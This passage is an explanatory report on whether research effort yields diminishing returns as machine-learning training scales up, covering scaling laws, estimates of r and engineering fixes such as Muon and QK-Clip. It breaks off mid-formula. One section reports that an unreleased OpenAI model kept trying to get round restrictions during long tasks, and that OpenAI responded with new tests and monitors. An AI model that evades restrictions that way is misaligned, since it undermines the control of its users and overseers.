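# Diminishing returns to research effort when machine learning systems move to new scales

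## What research effort, returns and scale mean here

Developers of machine learning systems train each new generation of models with far more computation than the last, and methods that suited the old scale often need new engineering or research to suit the new one. One example is the rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. A language model improves with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and with more training text, but on a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra computation into a larger model. Two years later, in what is known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, DeepMind researchers reported that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a budget a hundred times larger should go to a model with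 ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text.

At modest sizes the choice hardly matters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, put the two rules about level for a training run of 10^20 arithmetic operations. At the size of the largest recent runs, a developer who kept to the older rule would need roughly ten times the computation, perhaps more, to get an equally good model. (The tenfold figure is a projection that takes the Chinchilla formula to be correct. It does not come from training a giant model both ways.)

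Finding the newer rule took research labour that would have achieved almost nothing at the old size. How much AI research is work of this kind, and how much of it carries over when models grow again? If models stopped growing, would each researcher achieve more because they no longer had to redo earlier work, or less because growth had been producing the gains?

### Scale and how fast it grows

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments), so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. From here on, "scale" means training compute unless the text names another quantity. The frontier is the largest scale at which anyone is training or deploying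 models at a given date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly four million times the compute of the example model.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures for 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold about every 17 months. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which means a tenfold increase takes between 15 and 20 months. Frontier training compute has gone through about four tenfold increases since 2020.

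Developers reached this scale by running more chips in parallel, using better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, but argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027, and growth in scale could then slow unless they make up the difference with still more chips.

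A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its training compute, size and data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute; Kaplan's group found an exponent of about that size. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent.

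### Software progress

Better methods also lower the loss, and researchers usually express the improvement in units of compute. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 the next, software has become five times as efficient. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 3 percent as much training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only if one excludes the compute used to train BERT.

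The corresponding measure for a single method is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If a model needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss with the old method and 10^22 FLOP with the new one, the gain is 3.

A method with a gain of 3 at one scale may not keep that gain as models grow. A scale-independent improvement has the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, so a method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP still has a gain of 2 at 10^25, and a developer could measure it once on a very small model. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with training compute. Forethought gives the made-up example of a method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. The Chinchilla rule is also scale-dependent, with almost no gain at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of about 10 at the frontier. The gain can also shrink with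 scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

Researchers therefore care about transfer, the degree to which a setting or result found at small scale holds at a larger one. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so transfer was good for those properties. If the claim is right, transfer is poor for the data filter, and a small experiment would lead the developer to the wrong choice.

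### Research effort and r

Research effort is the labour that goes into improving AI software. Nobody records it directly, so analysts count people. To study image recognition, for example, Epoch counted the people who had published papers that touched on both computer vision and deep learning. Such a count misses changes in the average researcher's ability. It also combines the search for better methods with adaptation work, which is the engineering and research needed to make existing methods work at a larger scale. An engineer who spends a year getting last year's training code to run across ten times as many chips adds one researcher-year to the total, and so does a colleague who spends the year inventing a better architecture.

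The usual measure of returns to research effort is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to E^r, where E is all the effort the field has ever put in. Because E is cumulative, doubling the number of researchers makes it grow faster but does not immediately double it.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works through what different values of r imply. One more doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of E, so E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The table applies this to an imaginary field that has used 1,000 researcher-years so far.

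| r | Factor by which cumulative effort must grow for the next doubling | Further researcher-years for that doubling | Further researcher-years for the doubling after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1,690 | 4,550 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 260 | 330 |

Returns diminish in every row, since even at r = 3 each doubling takes more labour than the last. The labour needed for a doubling rises faster than efficiency when r is below 1, and more slowly when r is above 1. Economists and forecasters argue about r because of this threshold. Suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each doubling of software efficiency would then double the research workforce. By Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, each successive doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before at r = 0.7, and only 63 percent as long at r = 3. Published estimates of r fall on both sides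 of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a rough calculation that such feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that the simple version of r treats labour as the only source of progress, when experiments probably matter as well. Experiment compute is the computing power spent on testing ideas rather than on the final training run. Fifty tests at a thousandth of the final run's scale use a twentieth as much compute as that run, while fifty at a tenth of its scale use five times as much.

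### Five things called diminishing returns

People use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least five different problems in this debate. Four of them reduce what a year of research labour achieves. The fifth is that loss falls slowly as compute rises. This concerns what a developer gains from more computing power, and it would happen even if nobody did any research.

Improvements can get harder to find because researchers make the easy ones first, which economists call "fishing out". In one of Eth and Davidson's toy examples, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the next takes six and the one after that eighteen. Sorting is a clear example from outside machine learning. Mathematicians have proved the minimum number of comparisons needed by any method that sorts a list by comparing its items. The best methods are already close to that minimum, so even a lone researcher with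 free computers and no rivals could reduce the number of comparisons only slightly.

Adaptation work differs in that the effort goes into keeping a known method usable. An engineer who gets old training code to run on ten times as many chips has not run short of ideas and need not be duplicating anyone else's work. Adaptation recurs with each tenfold step and would stop if scale stopped growing, whereas fishing out would be expected to continue.

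Another difficulty is testing whether an idea works. Epoch's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If only a test near the frontier can show whether an idea works, each test needs more compute as frontier models grow. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points out that more compute has not let developers run more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier model needs more compute too. A lab with a sound new idea might have to wait six months for enough chips to try it at full size, and the delay would come entirely from the compute needed for the test.

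People disagree about how often a test must be that large. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale. Both could be right if people invent methods on small models but learn how valuable they are only on large ones. Better software also makes the need for large tests less of a constraint, because it makes an experiment of any given size cheaper.

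Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If ten laboratories discover the same trick in the same month, nine of them have added nothing, even if the trick was easy to find and test. Forethought's model represents this by raising the number of parallel researchers to a power λ, with a central guess of 0.6. At that value, thirty times as many researchers would multiply effective research effort by about eight. The 0.6 is an assumption, and Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI systems doing research, which could share what they know more easily than people do.

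When newspapers report that scaling has hit diminishing returns, they usually mean that loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the scaling law above, running the same code with ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, describes these as "extremely poor returns to scale". He may well be right, but we could not infer anything about r from that. A shallow curve makes research look more productive when its gains are measured in compute. With the same exponent, a new method that cuts loss by 1 percent matches a 22 percent increase in training compute.

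An estimate of r combines several of these problems. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates two of them, fishing out and the need for costly experiments, by examining how far labour can substitute for research compute. Forethought's model defines r as λα/β, where λ falls as duplication gets worse, α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute, and β rises as improvements become harder to find. The formula has no term for adaptation work. If half of all researchers spent their time on it, an analyst who fitted the model to historical data would see slow progress relative to the number of researchers and would probably attribute it to ideas getting harder to find.

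### Two opposed arguments

The case for high hidden returns rests on that possible mistake. On this view, the frontier grows tenfold every year and a half or so, and people who might have looked for better methods spend their time getting old ones to run at the new size, but the headcount still includes them. If so, measured r is too low, and each researcher would achieve more if the field stopped scaling up. The opposing argument is that much of the progress credited to researchers comes from growth in scale. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, many measured efficiency gains may come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent improvements, which become more valuable as compute rises even without further discoveries. Forethought adds that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and it therefore cuts its estimate of r for a world with fixed hardware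 by a little under half. If this side is right, measured r is too high, and a halt to scaling would slow software progress. The Chinchilla rule fits either argument, because it can be seen as a repair that growth in scale forced on researchers or as an improvement that owes nearly all of its tenfold value to that growth.

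## What has to be redone when training or deployment grows

Ten times the training compute usually means a larger model that trains for longer on more chips, and any of those changes can break code that worked before. One of the fullest public accounts of the repairs is *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 is a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer contains 384 sub-networks, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token, so only about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The largest runs therefore probably involve problems that nobody has described in public.

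### Splitting a model over more chips

A model with a billion parameters fits on one chip. Each parameter takes two bytes, and training needs another four to add up its gradient (the correction computed from the model's errors), for a total of 6 gigabytes. Moonshot's K2 needs about 6 terabytes by the same calculation, and the H800 chips used to train it hold 80 gigabytes each, so Moonshot spread every copy of the model over 256 chips.

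Engineers split training across chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism divides single matrices among chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers, and text passes from one group to the next. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and then combine their gradients. *Dion* (2025), a paper on optimizers for distributed training, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which takes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Moonshot combined 16 pipeline stages with 16-way expert parallelism.

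When a model is split across chips, two chips that each hold half a matrix must exchange partial results before either can continue, and pipeline stages sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Much of the engineering is scheduling chips to calculate while data is in transit, and a schedule that suits one model may not suit a larger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a schedule called DualPipe with its 671-billion-parameter V3 model. DualPipe doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, judged that this would take too much memory for a model of more than a trillion parameters, so its engineers adapted an older schedule.

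They then found that the intermediate results of the calculation did not fit in the remaining memory. They recomputed some results when needed if doing so took little compute, compressed others, and moved the rest to the servers' ordinary memory and back.

Some of this work carries over. Moonshot chose a layout that runs on any multiple of 32 servers, so its small experiments and its final run could share one configuration. The successor model has the same 1.04 trillion parameters, and its technical report describes the same layout, as quoted in *Kimi K2.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. Moonshot did not have to redo that part of the work while the model stayed the same size.

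### Hardware failures

In a typical large run, all the chips finish one step before any starts the next, so one broken chip stops the rest. Suppose a single chip, with its share of the server and cables, stops a run once every five years. If failures are independent, a cluster of N chips stops N times as often.

| Chips | Average time between interruptions | Expected interruptions in 54 days |
|---|---|---|
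| 8 | 7.5 months | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 43 hours | 30 |
| 16,384 | 2.7 hours | 485 |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 2,960 |

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives an actual count to compare with the third row. Over 54 days, on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one interruption per 5.8 chip-years, or one per 7.4 chip-years for hardware alone, so the five-year guess was a little pessimistic. Data from one cluster cannot confirm that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, and they could rise faster if larger networks add faults of their own.

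The usual defence against failures is to save a copy of the model at intervals and restart from the latest one. If saves are 30 minutes apart and a restart takes 15, each failure wastes half an hour on average. That is about 1 percent of the time on 1,024 chips, too little to be worth fixing. At Llama 3's rate of failure it is about a sixth, and on 100,000 chips the run would make hardly any progress. Engineers therefore have to replace a recovery procedure that worked well at the old size. Meta did better than this example, with effective training time above 90 percent.

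### Low-precision arithmetic

Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move between chips faster, which matters more as models grow, but they are less precise. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near 1, its steps are about 0.008, but between 256 and 512 they are 2, so adding 0.5 to 300 gives 300.

A short training run may end before any values grow large enough to matter. Moonshot stored some intermediate results of K2's training in 8 bits after small experiments showed no measurable harm, but it did not calculate in 8 bits because a preliminary study had pointed to a risk of worse results.

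### Unstable training: the Muon optimizer from small models to Kimi K2

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Some runs recover within a few hundred steps, and others never do. Large runs are more prone to spikes partly because they are long. K2 trained for about 230,000 steps of 67 million tokens each, and a fault that takes 50,000 steps to develop will not show up in a 10,000-step test.

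One example is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The standard one, AdamW, treats each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, a matrix M, and makes the change equally strong in every direction that M contains, even if M is a hundred times larger in one direction than in another.

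The matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the directions, and Muon uses UVᵀ. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it. It first scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies a polynomial five times. Each application turns a strength x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and then 0.99, and the later rounds keep it within about 30 percent of 1.

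Muon beat AdamW on small language models. When Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot tried it on a larger model with more text, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, the advantage shrank. The weights (the parameters in the matrices) and the outputs of the layers kept growing, past the range in which bf16 is precise. The remedy was weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that the original Muon had left out:

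W_t = W_{t−1} − η(O_t + λW_{t−1})

Here W is the weight matrix, O is Muon's equalised update, η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ sets the decay. With K2's main settings, η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.002 percent per step. This removes 2 percent over a thousand steps and halves any weight that gets no other updates over 35,000 steps, so decay matters far more in a long run than in a short test. Liu and colleagues tested weight decay on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount of text. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than plain Muon or AdamW.

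The shapes of the matrices caused a separate problem. UVᵀ is an A × B matrix with min(A, B) directions of strength 1, so its average squared entry is min(A, B)/AB, or 1/max(A, B). The typical entry of an update is the square root of that, which is 0.031 for a matrix 1,024 wide and 0.008 for one 16,384 wide. Wide matrices therefore learn too slowly, while small ones can change so fast that training becomes unstable. Multiplying each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B) corrects this and makes the updates about the same size as AdamW's, so developers can keep the learning rates they tuned for AdamW. An 800-million-parameter test model reached a validation loss of 2.789 with this scaling, compared with 2.812 when every matrix used the same factor.

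Muon also had to run on many chips. AdamW lets each chip update its own slice of a matrix without the rest, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix. Liu and colleagues wrote a version in which each chip collects the missing slices, computes the full update and keeps only its own part. They calculated that this sends at most 25 percent more data than AdamW, and they noticed no delay on their cluster.

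With these changes, Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The test models had 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon's fitted curve is slightly flatter than AdamW's, so the two curves, taken literally, imply that the gain narrows with scale. The team then trained Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. At 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with a matching model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored much higher on a coding test (37.2 percent against 29.3), about the same on general knowledge, and slightly lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

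K2 needed roughly thirty times Moonlight's compute, and a new fault appeared as Moonshot scaled up: attention scores grew too large. These scores determine how much one token draws on another, and each attention head computes them by multiplying a "query" by a "key". When Moonshot trained a mid-sized model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually cause loss spikes and sometimes make a run fail altogether. In Moonshot's experiments, the fault occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW.

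Existing remedies for unstable training did not suit K2. One limits the attention score after queries and keys are multiplied, which leaves the queries and keys themselves free to grow. Another standard remedy normalises queries and keys before the multiplication, but K2 could not use it because its attention never builds the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot had chosen this memory-saving form of attention to make deployment cheaper.

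Moonshot used QK-Clip, which checks the largest score S each head produced in the latest training step. If S is above 100, it shrinks that head's query and key weights so that the score would be multiplied by 100/S. For a score of 400, halving both the queries and the keys brings it back to 100. In K2's run, the largest scores climbed to 100 early, stayed there, and came down on their own after about 30 percent of training. According to the K2 report's appendix, as relayed in the Chinese commentary *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), 12.7 percent of heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards.

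| Model | What went wrong | Fix | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Weights grew too large | Weight decay | Lower final loss than AdamW or plain Muon |
| 0.8 billion parameters, wider layers | Update size varied with matrix shape | Scale each update by its matrix's shape | Validation loss 2.789 instead of 2.812 |
| Moonlight, 16 billion (3 billion active), 5.7 trillion tokens | Muon needs whole matrices, which lie in slices on many chips | Distributed version | At most 25 percent more data to send, no noticeable delay |
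| Mid-sized model, 53 billion (9 billion active) | Attention scores passed 1,000 | QK-Clip, which Moonshot then used for K2 | No lasting loss of quality in Moonshot's tests |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion (32 billion active), 15.5 trillion tokens | Scores reached the limit of 100 early on | QK-Clip held them there | No loss spikes |

The smooth run is good evidence that the combination works at this size. Measuring how much trouble QK-Clip prevented would take a second run of the same size without it.

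Other developers may still have to make their own fixes. *Dion* argues that Moonshot's distributed version of Muon would waste a lot of compute on a model like Llama 3 405B, because many of the chips that share a matrix would repeat the same work. Without this repetition, Muon should in theory add only 0.5 percent to the compute of such a run. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two models of a different design, with 30 and 72 billion parameters and up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, but one type of layer did better when the researchers switched it back to AdamW.

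### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One program generates the attempts and another updates the model's parameters, so the first needs a copy of the updated parameters after every round.

Copying a billion-parameter model from the training program to the inference program means moving 2 gigabytes, which is rarely a problem. Moonshot's K2 has about 2 terabytes of parameters, and the two programs divide them among the chips in different ways. Moonshot calculated that sending them through a shared file system would need several petabytes per second of total bandwidth to keep the delay small. It therefore wrote a separate program that broadcasts the complete set of parameters to every machine, and each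 machine keeps the part it needs. This moves several times more data than necessary, but it was faster than sending each machine only its own part because the machines spend less time waiting for one another. A full update takes under 30 seconds.

Long tasks cause a different kind of delay. If one attempt out of thousands takes an hour and the rest take five minutes, most of the chips sit idle for 55 minutes. Moonshot pauses long attempts and resumes them in the next round. Programming tasks also need somewhere to run code, so Moonshot built a system that runs more than 10,000 isolated environments at once.

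### GPT-4.5 and the cost of going first

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded a conversation with three people who had worked on GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the training; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, a researcher. The goal had been a tenfold step up from GPT-4. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, the project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. Preparation for the training run took about a year. For the last six to nine months of preparation, the machine-learning and systems teams designed the model and its infrastructure together. The team also did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk.

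GPT-4.5 could not be trained with the software used for GPT-4. In excerpts Lockwood collected in *GPT-4.5*, Tootoonchian explains that no single cluster had enough chips, so the run had to span several, and the team had to change how the system managed its state. They started the run with known problems unsolved. Hardware failed often at first, which Tootoonchian said is usual with a new generation of chips, and much less often as the team learned about the equipment. Early on, training was so slow that it was projected to finish in roughly two years, but the team cut that to a practical length during the run.

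One fault crashed the run only once every hundred to thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a programming library that most of the field uses. The bug was in a code path that few other users ever reach. Fixing it also fixed several other faults that had looked unrelated. Small tests can miss a bug like this for the same reason they can miss chip failures. Suppose it occurs on each chip once in ten million steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips would hit it every thousand steps, while a test of 100,000 steps on eight chips would have a 92 percent chance of missing it.

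Altman also asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 today. Paino said five to ten people, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI engineers say they can rebuild GPT-4 from scratch*. He pointed to GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre that OpenAI had since trained. Selsam added that doing something is much easier once you know that somebody has done it.

The size of the labour saving depends on which model Altman meant when he spoke of "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. According to dev.ua, which relays a report by Business Insider, he meant GPT-4, which would make the saving at least twentyfold. Deciphr AI's quotation applies the words to GPT-4.5, which would leave the size of GPT-4's original team, and therefore the saving, unknown. The five to ten people would also rely on better chips, and on software and a data centre that others had built and would maintain. Altman gave his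 estimate in conversation, and nobody has tested it. Even after a generous allowance for all that, reaching a scale for the first time seems to take many times the labour of returning to it.

If so, a developer that stayed at one scale could soon move most of its adaptation staff to other work, but a developer at the frontier still needs them for adaptation. Tootoonchian said that the GPT-4.5 run had been at the limit of what the team could keep running with its existing software. For another tenfold increase, he wanted a system that tolerates faults without people having to manage it.

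### Serving many users and long inputs

After training, more users or longer inputs also require new fixes, even if training compute stays the same. To avoid rereading the whole conversation for every new word, the model stores some numbers for each token so far. If these take 70 kilobytes per token, a chat of 1,000 tokens needs 70 megabytes and a document of 128,000 tokens needs 9 gigabytes. A thousand such documents at once would need 9 terabytes, more than four times the space that K2's parameters occupy.

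Scheduling also gets harder. A model reads many input tokens at once, which takes heavy calculation, but it writes a reply one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast chips can fetch data from memory. If the same chips do both, one user's long document can delay other users' replies. DeepSeek's solution, described in 2025, was to use separate groups of chips, with 32 in each group for reading and 144 in each group for writing. Over 24 hours in late February, the service took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each. It could reuse earlier results for 56 percent of the input because it had already processed the same text in a previous request.

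A small service would gain little from this design. DeepSeek's V3 model has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight for each token, so in a batch of 32 tokens each expert processes only one token on average. Keeping the experts busy takes thousands of simultaneous tokens, which only a service with heavy traffic has.

The compute needed to run a model also affects its design. DeepSeek's V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, but Moonshot gave K2 only 64. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent. With the loss exponent of 0.05 from the previous section, that is equivalent to 11 to 27 percent more training compute. But for inputs of 128,000 tokens, the extra heads would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83 percent. Moonshot gave up the lower loss because too many of its users would need long inputs. An analyst who looked only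 at training compute and loss would count this decision as slightly slower software progress.

Sometimes a model trains successfully but costs too much to serve. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but Fortune also reported that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering the model to outside developers because it was so expensive to run.

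### Monitoring models that work for long periods

Models now also work for longer without supervision, and checks that suited short answers are no longer enough. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its usual pre-deployment tests had missed some unwanted behaviour in an unreleased model designed for long, open-ended problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI's explanation that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying to get round it.

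OpenAI paused the model's internal use and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session, and gave users better ways to watch the model and step in. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of a violation grows with the number of actions, just as the chance of a failure grows with the number of chips. If one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, a task of ten actions has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation, and a task of 10,000 actions has a 63 percent chance. Long tasks are also harder to judge, because each step can look harmless when the sequence as a whole is not.

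Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring the following month to more of its models' work with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Stricter security for research systems took substantial engineering and significantly delayed frontier research, and in mid-August many tasks were still waiting for their systems to be upgraded. Besides long tasks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities as reasons for these measures.

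Little of the monitoring work depends directly on training compute. A model that became more capable through better methods alone would need the same monitoring. If the field stopped scaling up, the people who build monitors would probably still have enough work, although the engineers who split models across chips would run short of it.

### How much of the effort is adaptation?

No public source gives the share of a laboratory's effort that goes into adaptation work. The closest staff figure is Altman's remark about hundreds of people. If he meant GPT-4.5, that figure covers more than adaptation, because the same people also improved the training data and looked for better methods. Data work alone may be a large part of the effort. Epoch AI suspects that most software progress comes from better data, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

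Even with full records, it would be hard to separate adaptation from software progress. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* added weight decay, scaled updates and distributed code to keep an existing method working on larger models, which is adaptation. The same work also counts as software progress, because it let anyone training a large model cut training compute nearly in half.

For estimates of r, the trend in the share of research labour spent on adaptation matters more than the size of that share. If the share had always been half, the labour devoted to better methods would have doubled whenever total labour doubled. The measured r would then be correct, although each researcher would achieve less than without the adaptation work. Measured r is too low only if the share has been rising.

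## Whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale

Adapting to a new scale takes little time or compute when small experiments predict the results of large runs. If the learning rate that suits a small model also suits a large one, a developer can find it in an afternoon on a few chips. Otherwise the developer has to train something close to the full model several times, or guess and risk wasting the full run. Researchers have studied this kind of prediction most thoroughly for the learning rate, where they have largely solved the problem. They have had less success predicting which of two methods will work better at a larger scale.

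### Learning rates and the width of a network

The width of a network, n, is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Each output of a layer is a sum of n terms, one for each input. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only with √n. To compensate, the usual set-up shrinks the initial weights by the same factor. But training changes the weights in a direction related to the inputs, so the terms this adds to the sum reinforce each other instead of cancelling, and their total grows with n. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At the same learning rate, a network 32 times as wide therefore changes its outputs about 32 times as much in one step.

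Dividing the learning rate by 32 throughout the network does not work either. The first layer of a language model looks up each token's embedding, a stored list of numbers, without summing over the width, so at the lower rate the embeddings would learn 32 times too slowly.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which extended an earlier theoretical result to Adam. Their maximal update parametrization, or muP, gives each kind of layer its own rule for how the learning rate and initial weights change with width. The table shows how each setting changes when the width of a Transformer trained with Adam increases from 256 to 8,192.

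| Setting | Usual set-up | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | Unchanged | Divided by 32 |
| Learning rate, output layer | Unchanged | Divided by 32 |
| Typical initial weight, hidden layers | Divided by 5.7 | Divided by 5.7 |
| Typical initial weight, output layer | Divided by 5.7 | Divided by 32 |
| Extra scaling of attention scores, same number of heads | Divided by 5.7 | Divided by 32 |

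A developer who found that a learning rate of 0.001 worked best at width 256 would keep 0.001 for the wide model's embeddings and use about 0.00003 for its hidden layers. Attention scores need the stronger correction for the same reason as the hidden layers. Queries and keys become correlated during training, so the terms in their dot product stop cancelling.

Yang's group tested the idea on simple image-recognition networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one, if it trained at all. With muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. These networks used a simpler optimizer than Adam, and the muP rules differ somewhat between the two, but Transformers trained with Adam showed the same pattern. At width 8,192, the muP Transformer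 also beat an ordinary one whose learning rate the researchers had tuned directly, as expected if a single rate leaves the embeddings undertrained.

In its largest demonstration, "Tensor Programs V" tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used muP, a rule for adjusting training settings to model width, to transfer the results to a GPT-3-style model with 6.7 billion. The whole search took 7 percent of the compute needed to train the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison is imperfect because the second model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model needed 32-bit arithmetic because training kept diverging in 16-bit. These problems don't affect how little compute the search needed. The small model can stay the same size while the large one grows, so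 for a run with ten times the compute, the same search would take 0.7 percent. Once the rule is known, adapting these settings to a larger model takes very little further work.

### Depth, batch size and longer training

The theory behind muP covers only width. For everything else, *Tensor Programs V* relies on experiments, mostly with very small Transformers. The best initial size of the weights changed with depth, and transfer across depth worked for only one of two common arrangements of the normalisation layers. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not fit the method because they depend on both the amount of data and the size of the model. Changing the batch size or training length between the small test and the full run looked safe, provided the small test used batches of at least about 32 sequences and ran for at least about 5,000 steps.

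A learning rate tuned on a short training run can be too high for a longer one. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 models with different learning rates and amounts of text. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best rate fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00021 at 400 billion, a factor of about seven. The best rate also fell with longer training when they used muP, a method for carrying learning rates over from small models to larger ones.

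The drift follows a simple formula. For models with at least 760 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues fitted

best learning rate = C × N^−0.23 × D^−0.32

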